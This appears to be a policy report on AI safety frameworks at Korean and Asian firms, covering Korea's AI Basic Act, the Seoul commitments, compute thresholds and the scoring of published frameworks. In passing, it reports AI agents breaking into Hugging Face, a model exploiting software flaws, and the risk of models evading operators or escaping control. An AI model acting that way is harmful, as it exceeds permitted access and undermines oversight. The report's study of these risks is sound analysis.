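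*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (Cho Byeo-ri, 2026) reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, 212 of them about the Act's transparency duty. Seoul Shinmun reported that month that only about ten companies had asked the ministry to confirm whether their AI was high-impact. The ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of the year at the latest.

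Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 ask public bodies to consider buying AI products and support people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily. They do not deal with dangerous models, but two other proposals would. In March, the ministry cited basing the rule on actual risk instead of training compute as an example of a possible amendment. Companies had rightly complained that a model with high compute is not necessarily dangerous. However, a rule based on actual risk would have to describe a dangerous ability and a test for it, and Korean companies have not written either for themselves.

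The other proposal is a bill that opposition lawmaker Kim Seong-won and nine others introduced on 3 August. According to Se-jun's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026), it would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Officials could then act on a model trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP.

The government's general policy makes new duties of this kind less likely. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that on 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided to clarify existing rules for companies before adding obligations, except for misuse that puts lives or basic rights at real risk and that current law cannot handle. The committee is setting up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national action plan. Science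 minister Bae Kyung-hoon has rejected calls for a slowdown, saying Korea is in no position for one.

### What falls between the two sets of rules

The AI Basic Act leaves some risks uncovered for models like A.X K2, whose licence allows anyone to modify and redistribute the weights. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory finds that a retrained copy could help an amateur produce a pathogen. The duties for high-performance AI would not apply, because the model is far below the compute threshold. Weapons development is not one of the ten fields, and a criminal working at home is not a business providing AI. Other laws might punish the criminal, but the Act would not have required SK Telecom to test for this ability before release.

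The Act may not fully cover two of SK Telecom's projects. The company is working with SK Biopharm on cancer drugs, and says its technology has cut an early stage of research from one to two years down to five months. Such research may well not count as "healthcare" or "medical devices" under the Act, although it requires the kind of biological knowledge that worries weapons experts. SK Telecom also supplied the defence ministry with three compressed versions of A.X K1 for use across the armed forces. The Act does not apply to defence and national security, and the strategy committee wants a separate law for those areas.

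A company's own threshold could cover all three cases because it would apply to the model before anyone chose a use for it. The Act therefore does not currently replace such a threshold for any Korean developer.

### Does the law explain the companies' documents?

If no Korean model crosses the compute threshold, Korean companies have to plan for the rules on sensitive uses, and one would expect their policies to follow them. Naver's ASF 2.0 fits this expectation, since it takes its top risk category from high-impact AI. Companies must also review AI before launch. Naver and Kakao examine each service from planning onwards, which produces the records they would need to defend their conclusions to the ministry. Testing whether a model can evade its operators would not satisfy any duty that now applies to either company.

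The explanation works less well for earlier documents. Naver wrote about human disempowerment and biochemical weapons in June 2024, 19 months before the Act took effect, and KT included weapons among its risk categories in 2025. Both did so without a legal duty. Samsung had no duties under the Act in February 2025 either, but it kept to privacy, bias and reliability. The Japanese companies and Infosys use much the same language under different laws.

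The Act also cannot fully explain what Naver removed. Article 32 was written with loss of control in mind, so a company that wanted its policy to match the whole Act could have kept that category and explained that its models were below the threshold. Naver now describes its 2024 framework as managing the risks of "frontier AI models" and the new one as centred on services. That distinction is close to the Act's division between Article 32 and the articles on high-impact AI, and Naver kept the part that its current business is more likely to need.

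The law therefore probably influenced the form of Naver's new policy more than the decision to drop catastrophic risk. Products and customers explain the approaches of Samsung and the foreign companies better than the law does, and they explain much of Naver's change too. But because Naver based its strictest grade on a legal category, it does not control the definition. The ministry has suggested narrowing high-impact AI from systems "used" in the ten fields to those "intended" for use there. If parliament agreed, some of Naver's services might no longer need an impact assessment before launch, even though their risks would be the same.

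## Whether thresholds matter for firms behind the frontier

The AI Basic Act's compute rule exempts Korean models because none has used enough training compute. Naver and Samsung could similarly argue that the Seoul commitments do not apply to their models, because the UK and Republic of Korea governments' text covers only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. That limit applies to the good practices, such as red-teaming, as well as to the thresholds.

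On this view, only the few leading laboratories need thresholds, because they reach each dangerous ability first. By the time a follower reaches it, the leaders have tested it and defenders have had time to prepare. A weaker model gives a criminal little that a better one wouldn't. A company that builds on another developer's model can also rely on that developer's tests.

Being behind the frontier does not excuse Naver and Samsung from publishing a framework, because both promised to do so. In a short framework, a company could state that its models are behind the frontier, explain how it knows this, and say when it will check again. In August 2024, however, Naver called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model.

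### Where the Korean and Japanese models stand

Since 2025, the Korean government has run a competition to develop foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. The competition began with five teams and provides processors and data. Naver was one of the entrants (Nam Hyuk-woo, 2026, *[비욘드IT] 독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*), but it was out before the second round. The science ministry announced the results of that round in August 2026.

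| Team | Result by August 2026 | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Advanced, 70.6 points | Gold-medal standard on this year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems |
| Upstage | Advanced, 69.9 points | Handles up to a million tokens of text at once |
| LG AI Research | Advanced in third place | Largest model, but the lowest benchmark score of the four |
| Motif Technologies | Eliminated | Best score on an independent index, but weaker marks for usefulness |
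| Naver and NC AI | Out before the second round | |

Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert opinion for 35 and user opinion for 25. Safety was not a separate category, although the experts credited LG for how it manages AI risks, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. The ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027.

The independent index combines results from a range of difficult benchmarks that the company Artificial Analysis runs on models. Lee Kyung-tae's *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* gives the ministry's comparison. In January, the best Korean model scored 32 and the world leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 51. By August, Motif 3 had reached 47 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 63, so the gap had narrowed from 19 points to 16. Motif 3 ranked sixth in the world among open-weight models.

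These scores support the argument from the definition. Segye Ilbo's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다* reports that the government originally wanted 95 per cent of the performance of the best models from the previous six months. Against Claude Opus 5, that would be a score of about 60, but Motif 3 had 75 per cent of the leader's score. It also scored lower than GPT-5.2 did in January. If Artificial Analysis used the same scale both times, the best Korean model was more than seven months behind.

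Japanese models appear to be further back. OhmyNews reports that only American, Chinese and Korean models scored above 40. Only those three countries have a model on Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2026. Artificial Analysis may not have tested every Japanese model, but nothing in these results suggests that NTT or SoftBank's SB Intuitions is close to the frontier.

### How quickly followers catch up

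The first reply is that firms behind the frontier soon reach the leaders' current capabilities. The best evidence concerns open-weight models, and most of the strongest ones are Chinese.

| Measure | What it compares | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General ability, combined from many benchmarks | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Epoch's Cyber ECI | Cyber ability only, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the top open model | 6 to 7 months |
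| UK AI Security Institute's narrow tasks | Separate hacking skills, in 70 tasks from novice to expert level | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges | Long attacks on simulated networks, without human help | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |

The cyber figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dated 16 October 2026, is the newest of these. The UK institute, a government body, published its results in July as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One of the institute's cyber ranges is a company network of about 20 machines, where a full 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The ranges have no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

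It is unclear whether the gap is closing. The UK institute's figure has fallen since it measured 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general figure has risen slightly, from an earlier average of three months to four. British and American government testers later found that Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's four-month gap would be nearly eight months.

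Even eight months is short compared with the time companies take to revise their policies. Naver, for example, took two years to replace its first framework. A company that doesn't write a threshold until its models are dangerous will probably be too late.

There is a strong case that a Korean threshold would achieve little while better models are freely available. Anyone who wants a hacking assistant can download GLM-5.3, so withholding Motif 3 would hardly slow them down. But this depends on what other developers do. If the companies ahead of Motif stopped publishing their weights, Motif's model would become the best one a criminal could get. And if every developer behind the frontier justifies publishing its weights by pointing to a better model elsewhere, none of them has a reason to stop.

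The Korean government's new goal is to surpass open models from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba, Park Jong-jin of the Electronic Times reported in October. A Korean developer that did so and published its weights could no longer defend the release by saying that criminals could already download a better model.

The delay also helps defenders more against some dangers than others. Six months may be enough for a software company to fix flaws that a leading model has found, but hospitals and governments could do much less in that time about a model that helps an amateur produce a pathogen.

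### What a firm adds to someone else's model

NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that Naver was using its own data to fine-tune Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra to develop HyperCLOVA X. Nvidia has signed the Seoul commitments and published a risk framework, so Naver has a better claim than most firms to rely on the original developer.

How far Naver can rely on Nvidia's testing depends on what Nvidia tested. A developer can test a model as released, or test what others could turn it into. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example policy for companies behind the leaders, calls for the second, more demanding approach, in which evaluators fine-tune the model, even on harmful tasks, connect it to useful tools and let several copies work together. If Nvidia did all this and the model still failed at dangerous tasks, Naver's fine-tuning on Korean text is unlikely to change the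 result. If Nvidia tested only the released model, Naver has to run the remaining tests itself.

Adding tools or combining models can make a system more capable even when nobody retrains a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It completes the whole task in 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, of attempts. If the company adds a second model that catches mistakes and raises the rate to 98 per cent a step, the two together complete the task in 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent, of attempts. Both developers may have tested their models honestly and found neither very capable at the task. In ASF 2.0, Naver gave the use of several models in one service as a reason for assessing the service.

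Companies often add tools to a model after launch, and its original test results are weak evidence of what it can do with them. South Korea's state-backed AI service for the public is an example, though one far from catastrophic risk. It is due in December 2026 as a chatbot, and officials plan to add agents next year that book train tickets and alert people to public benefits. Park Yoon-kyu, who heads the agency in charge, admitted that planners initially gave little attention to privacy and side effects, according to SBS's *모두의 AI, KTX 예매 등 에이전트 서비스 추가…안전장치 강화*. The agency is now discussing guardrails with the three groups of companies involved.

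### Much more computing power

These companies' position could change quickly because they expect far more computing power. Naver's June agreement with Nvidia started at 55 megawatts of data centre capacity at Sejong, with the aim of reaching a gigawatt. Nvidia set no timetable for the gigawatt, which depends on the electricity supply, according to The Korea Herald's *Nvidia taps Naver for gigawatt-scale AI cloud push in Korea*. NAVER (2026) announced in July that the first phase would grow to 200 megawatts, at a cost of $10 billion. The investment company Brookfield will provide up to $9 billion and Nvidia $1 billion, and Naver will cover the rest.

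If each processor needs 2 kilowatts including cooling, 200 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them, enough to reach the AI Basic Act's compute threshold in about a month. Naver is unlikely to use them that way, since it plans to rent much of the capacity to other AI companies. But Naver would no longer face the shortage of processors that has kept Korean models below the threshold.

The state plans something similar for the winners of its competition and others. Cho Jung-heon (2026), in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진*, reports that the draft budget for 2027 includes 4.7 trillion won for a separate project to build a model at the global frontier. Of this, 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors. The three teams left in the competition each have about 1,000 older processors. The government expects to start choosing a developer for the project early in 2027,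 once parliament approves the money.

A model can also improve a great deal without being retrained from scratch. LG AI Research trained K-EXAONE 2.0 for another eight weeks and released the result as K-EXAONE 2.5. By LG's own measurements, the model's score on a test of automating office work rose from 16.9 to 74.6. Lee Seung-woo points out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that LG chose to compare the new model with one of DeepSeek's lighter models, and that it still trailed GLM-5.3 on three of four agent tests. The gain is large nonetheless, and it took less time than the three months between assessments in Naver's 2024 framework.

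### A framework for companies that are behind

METR's example policy for such companies has two stages. In the first, a company runs only cheap benchmark tests. It treats its model as safe from catastrophic misuse as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below set levels on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below set levels on benchmarks for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
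- The company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

When one condition fails, the company must move to the second stage and test directly for dangerous abilities, for instance with the kind of laboratory trial G42 describes. METR leaves the scores blank for each company to fill in, but gives reference values. On a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 57.4 per cent.

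Suppose a company writes 50 per cent into that blank. Its first model scores 38, and its second, trained with four times the compute, scores 46. If each fourfold increase adds 8 points, the 4 points needed to reach 50 require √4 = 2 times the second model's compute. The company then knows, before it buys any processors, that a third model trained with twice the compute of the second would probably start the second stage. METR asks companies to make such forecasts and share them with an outside auditor every three to six months.

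In the second stage, the company may scale up a model only as far as an internal committee and an outside organisation have approved. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is good enough for the model's abilities, it must halt frontier development. It repeats the tests every six months, or when it trains a model with four times the effective compute of the last one tested.

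METR's *Published company policies* describes the example as illustrative, not as a recommendation. Benchmarks are a crude guide, and a company that sets its threshold scores too low will pay for expensive tests of a harmless model. Still, running a few public benchmarks costs very little compared with training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the company runs the expensive tests only if the model reaches the threshold scores.

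METR suggests the leading models of early 2024 as the standard. Because that standard is fixed, a company could not improve every year and remain exempt, as it can under the Seoul text's moving definition. GPT-4o scored 76.6 per cent on METR's example mathematics benchmark. SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 97.1 per cent on problems from a harder competition, so it would almost certainly fail the first condition. SK Telecom would then have to start with the second stage, even though its model is well behind the best models of 2026.

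### The complaint about who writes the rules

Some Koreans see the leading AI firms' role in AI safety as a problem in itself. In September 2026, Kim Dong-won of ZDNet Korea reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body, which could start work by early 2027. It would decide how to test frontier models and respond to accidents. The article's headline called AI safety "a league of their own" in which those with the technology write the rules. Kim Myung-joo, who heads Korea's AI Safety Institute, told ZDNet Korea that the country must quickly acquire both frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it. He wants Korea to take part in discussing restrictions instead of being subject to them.

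The complaint is fair, because companies that write the tests can choose ones that suit their own products and may overlook weaknesses that appear only in Korean. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that thresholds are a matter for the leading companies. Signatories of the Seoul commitments set their own thresholds, so Naver and Samsung have been able to propose a different standard since May 2024.

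Kim Myung-joo's second requirement may also be easier to meet than his first. British and American institutes test Chinese models, and a Korean institute could test foreign models too. Staffing is a more immediate obstacle. Korea had six safety evaluators, according to a ZDNet Korea headline from the day before.

### What would settle the matter for a given firm

Whether a company can leave thresholds to the leading firms is partly a factual question, which four comparisons would largely answer.

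| What to compare | It can wait if | It needs its own threshold if |
|---|---|---|
| Its model with the leaders of early 2024, on biology, chemistry and cyber benchmarks | The model scores well below them | The model comes close or does better |
| Its finished system with the outside model underneath, on the same dangerous tasks | The two do equally well | Its fine-tuning, tools or extra models improve the result |
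| Its model with the best one anyone can download | It is no better at any dangerous task | It is better at one, such as writing fraudulent messages in Korean |
| Its next model with the scores that would start heavier testing | The forecast stays well below them | The model could pass them before the company has tests and staff ready |

Any one result in the last column would be enough, because each removes a reason to rely on someone else. For the small models on Samsung's phones, the first comparison would probably support waiting. Naver would learn the most from the second comparison, which would show what its own training adds to Nvidia's model. NTT could start with the first comparison, which its published results for tsuzumi 2 do not cover.

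LG AI Research intends to finish a model with frontier-level performance by January 2027, according to its co-head, Lim Woo-hyung. LG never signed the Seoul commitments, but if it meets that goal, it will have built the kind of model they describe and will find it harder to justify waiting to set thresholds.

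## Whether published frameworks constrain the firms

A company can set a threshold and then ignore it, or loosen it when a promising model gets too close. If companies do this routinely, it hardly matters whether Naver and Samsung write about weapons or privacy, because neither kind of document would constrain them. But a stated limit gives employees, journalists and regulators a standard to check the company's conduct against. Much of the evidence comes from American developers, which have had thresholds for longer than most Asian developers.

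### How METR classifies the documents

In December 2025, METR counted Naver's first framework among twelve frontier safety policies and compared them on nine elements. As of 20 November 2026, METR had not updated that comparison to assess Naver's new framework, ASF 2.0. The last column below applies METR's definitions to ASF 2.0.

| Element | Policies with it, out of 12 | Naver in 2024 | ASF 2.0 |
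|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | No | No |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | No | No |
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes | Unclear |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No | No |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | No | No |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Yes | Yes, before and after launch |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes | Yes |
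| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | Yes | Yes |

Naver's 2024 framework was the only one of the twelve frameworks with no measures to protect model weights from theft. One entry for ASF 2.0 is unclear because Naver does not say that it will hold back a service that fails its tests. In 2024, Naver wrote that it should deploy a system only if the safeguards had proved effective.

ASF 2.0 therefore keeps at least four of the five elements that METR found in 2024, although Naver has dropped loss of control and no longer names weapons. It can keep them because several apply to any kind of harm. For example, a company can make its board accountable for the risk of insulting chatbot replies as easily as for the risk of nerve agents.

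METR sorted the documents by more than their subject. It includes the Canadian developer Cohere's framework, which covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. But it lists Samsung's document separately, as an on-device framework, and says IBM summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks.

According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere explained that it left out radiological, nuclear and self-replication risks because it considers research on them too immature to rely on. Samsung could make a similar case for omitting catastrophic risks from a policy on phones, but it has not, and Naver has not explained why it dropped loss of control.

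### Ten per cent for Naver

Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas and scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion. A company scored higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

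| | Overall | Finding risks | Setting limits on risk | Reducing risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Naver (2024 framework) | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

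Naver came eleventh. It did best on governance, with 90 per cent for giving the final decision to its board or the board's risk management committee, a score that only OpenAI matched. But it got 10 per cent for how staff report risks to senior managers and the board, and nothing for internal audit.

If ASF 2.0 kept the 18 per cent for governance and scored zero in the other three areas, its overall score would be

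(0 + 0 + 0 + 18) / 4 = 4.5 per cent,

so Naver would lose only 5.5 points. Its first framework said so little about how to handle severe risks that it had few points to lose by dropping them.

The highest scores are low too. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The researchers deliberately set a high standard to measure how far AI companies were from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. All twelve companies score below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they accept. The median score for measures against loss of control, a danger Naver removed from its policy, is 6 per cent, so the other companies also handle it badly.

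The scores measure what companies have written, not whether the limits are sensible or the companies obey them. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, says it will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of honesty. Both limits are measurable, but a model that was dishonest 49 per cent of the time would pass the second. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

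On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from smaller companies, or that companies behind the frontier may make ambitious promises more readily because they face less pressure to carry them out. The second explanation is a reason for caution about G42, which came third. Its thresholds are much better than anything Naver has published, but G42 will give up little by keeping to them until it has a valuable model that reaches one.

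### The AI Safety Index and the firms it leaves out

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. For the summer edition, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. The experts graded each company in the areas they knew and decided how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

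Three of the nine companies are Asian, all of them Chinese. The table adds three Western companies for comparison.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | D- (0.88) | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | C- | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B- |
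| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | C- |
| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta on current harms, a category that covers privacy, watermarking and safety benchmark results. They did worse on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks and trials of how much a model helps people cause harm. A company can therefore be fairly good at what responsible-AI language describes and still fail on severe risks. Outsiders can infer little from Samsung's focus on privacy and bias about whether it tests for more severe risks.

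The grades also give little support to the idea that signing the Seoul commitments makes a company safer. Z.ai signed and Alibaba Cloud did not, yet their scores differ by only a hundredth of a point, and Mistral signed and came last. Six companies are too few to prove anything, and the reviewers graded Z.ai before it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each a D- for safety frameworks, though neither had published one. The institute attributes these grades largely to Chinese regulation, which it explained to the reviewers so that they would not judge Chinese companies by Western disclosure practices. Reviewers would need a similar explanation to grade a Korean company, since the AI Basic Act already requires some of what an American company might promise voluntarily.

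Naver and Samsung are not in the index, so its reviewers did not check whether they had kept the Seoul commitments, which is one of the 37 indicators. Their absence is not a failing grade. The institute chose companies mainly by their position on a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026 and their continued investment in frontier models, and it wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

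### The promise of a framework for severe risks

Stelling and colleagues count the twelve companies in their study as having kept their promise to publish a framework, and name six signatories that had not. Samsung and IBM, the other two of the twenty signatories, appear on neither list. No one is responsible for settling such cases. The update history of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' official page lists added signatories, but not whether they published a framework.

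Naver can reasonably claim that it kept the promise at first. It published a document on two severe risks well before the deadline, though the document set no measurable threshold for either. It is less clear whether ASF 2.0 keeps the promise.

In Naver's favour, the Seoul text lets a company change its approach if it explains why, and Naver gave three reasons for turning to services. A threshold may also depend on how people use a model. Naver's new categories include threats to the lives of members of the public, which would cover a chemical attack. Lee describes the change as an expansion from technical models to services and users, which suggests that the framework still covers models.

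The main argument against Naver rests on the word "focused" in the promise of "a safety framework focused on severe risks", because Naver's categories do not separate severe risks from minor ones. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) provides a more detailed test. According to the paper, these frameworks typically focus on catastrophic risks. In them, a developer specifies how its systems could lead to catastrophe, how it gathers evidence of what a system can do, which safeguards are adequate for a given level of capability, and how it will keep to the framework.

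ASF 2.0 does reasonably well on the last of these, with its review process and three layers of oversight. Its tests measure whether a service works as intended and whether it gives harmful or inaccurate answers, but it doesn't describe how AI could cause a catastrophe or tie safeguards to capability levels. ASF 2.0 alone therefore doesn't keep the promise. The two frameworks together might, if Naver still applies the 2024 one, and the company could clarify that with a brief statement.

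Samsung's case is weaker. It published its framework on time, but the document names no severe risks, and Samsung presents it as fulfilling the less demanding Seoul AI Business Pledge. Having no frontier models would justify a very short framework, but Samsung has not published even a short one that addresses severe risks.

Signing benefited both Naver and Samsung, because readers of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* would have credited them with a promise to hold back dangerous AI. Neither company has since published a rule that fully implements that promise.

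### American limits that moved

Several American companies have weakened their original promises, so it would be unfair to compare Samsung's and Naver's omissions with those original versions.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It would pause training if a model needed stronger security than it had (May 2025) | No promise to pause on its own (February 2026) |
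| Google DeepMind | AI accelerates AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | AI accelerates it substantially from "historical rates" (September 2025) |
| xAI | Outside teams would test its safeguards (February 2025) | It "may" give outside teams fuller versions of its publications (August 2025) |

Anthropic's change matters most because its policy had been the model for many others and scored highest in the study by Stelling and colleagues, who assessed the earlier version. A policy without a unilateral pause is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which makes no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic did explain its reasons at length, in line with the Seoul commitments. METR lists four further versions of the policy since February, so anyone checking whether Anthropic has complied needs to know which version applies.

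The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Some companies now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what rivals already offer. Stelling and colleagues warn that this kind of comparison can lower standards across an industry.

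xAI's case is less defensible. An early draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The company may have had a good reason to think the draft thresholds were too low, but it published none with the change, according to Stelling and colleagues. METR still credits xAI with thresholds and with a condition for halting deployment. The Future of Life Institute considers xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure connects a breach to a decision about release.

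### A threshold that changed a release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a published threshold can restrain a company. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires special safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level, even during development, and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out the model reaching its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it declared Astra its first model to cross that threshold. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

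OpenAI had written the threshold more than a year earlier, before anyone knew which product it would affect. Without it, OpenAI could have described Astra as powerful but manageable and left the public to guess what that meant. However, OpenAI ran the assessment itself, and its leadership can accept the remaining risk without its safety advisers' agreement. OpenAI also had a strong reason for caution after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the threshold was probably not the only cause.

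Anthropic held back its Mythos model even though it had never set a formal threshold for cyber risk. Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, in some cases for less than $50 a run, and Anthropic judged it too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Because the decision rested on Anthropic's judgement and not on a written limit, outsiders had no way to predict it, and they would have had no text to cite if Anthropic had released the model without those restrictions.

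The strongest constraint in that episode came from the US government. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June 2026, and within days the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered its suspension, which no company framework gives an outsider the power to do.

### When a company's own words become enforceable

Some governments have begun to attach legal consequences to developers' published frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it. A company that violates its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

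Such a law could encourage companies to write vaguely, unless regulators also insist on clear thresholds. If a developer promises to withhold any model that helps untrained volunteers make a toxin, a court could examine the test results to see whether it kept that promise. It is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise to take "appropriate safety measures".

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring developers that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. This requirement would prevent the problem in G42's framework, where the company plans to write its next threshold only after a model has reached the current one.

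Naver and Samsung are probably outside California's rule, since neither trains models on the scale of the largest American developers. A written threshold would constrain them mainly by letting outsiders see when they weakened their commitments. The earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework contained a number, so researchers could show that the company had loosened its wording. Naver had once named loss of control as a risk, so researchers can see that it later dropped it. Samsung has never stated a limit on dangerous models, so outsiders could not tell if it became less careful about them.

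Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes to their frameworks, with the reason for each, so that outsiders can distinguish changes that reflect lessons learned from changes that weaken the framework. Naver promises regular reports on its safety work and could include such a log in the next one.
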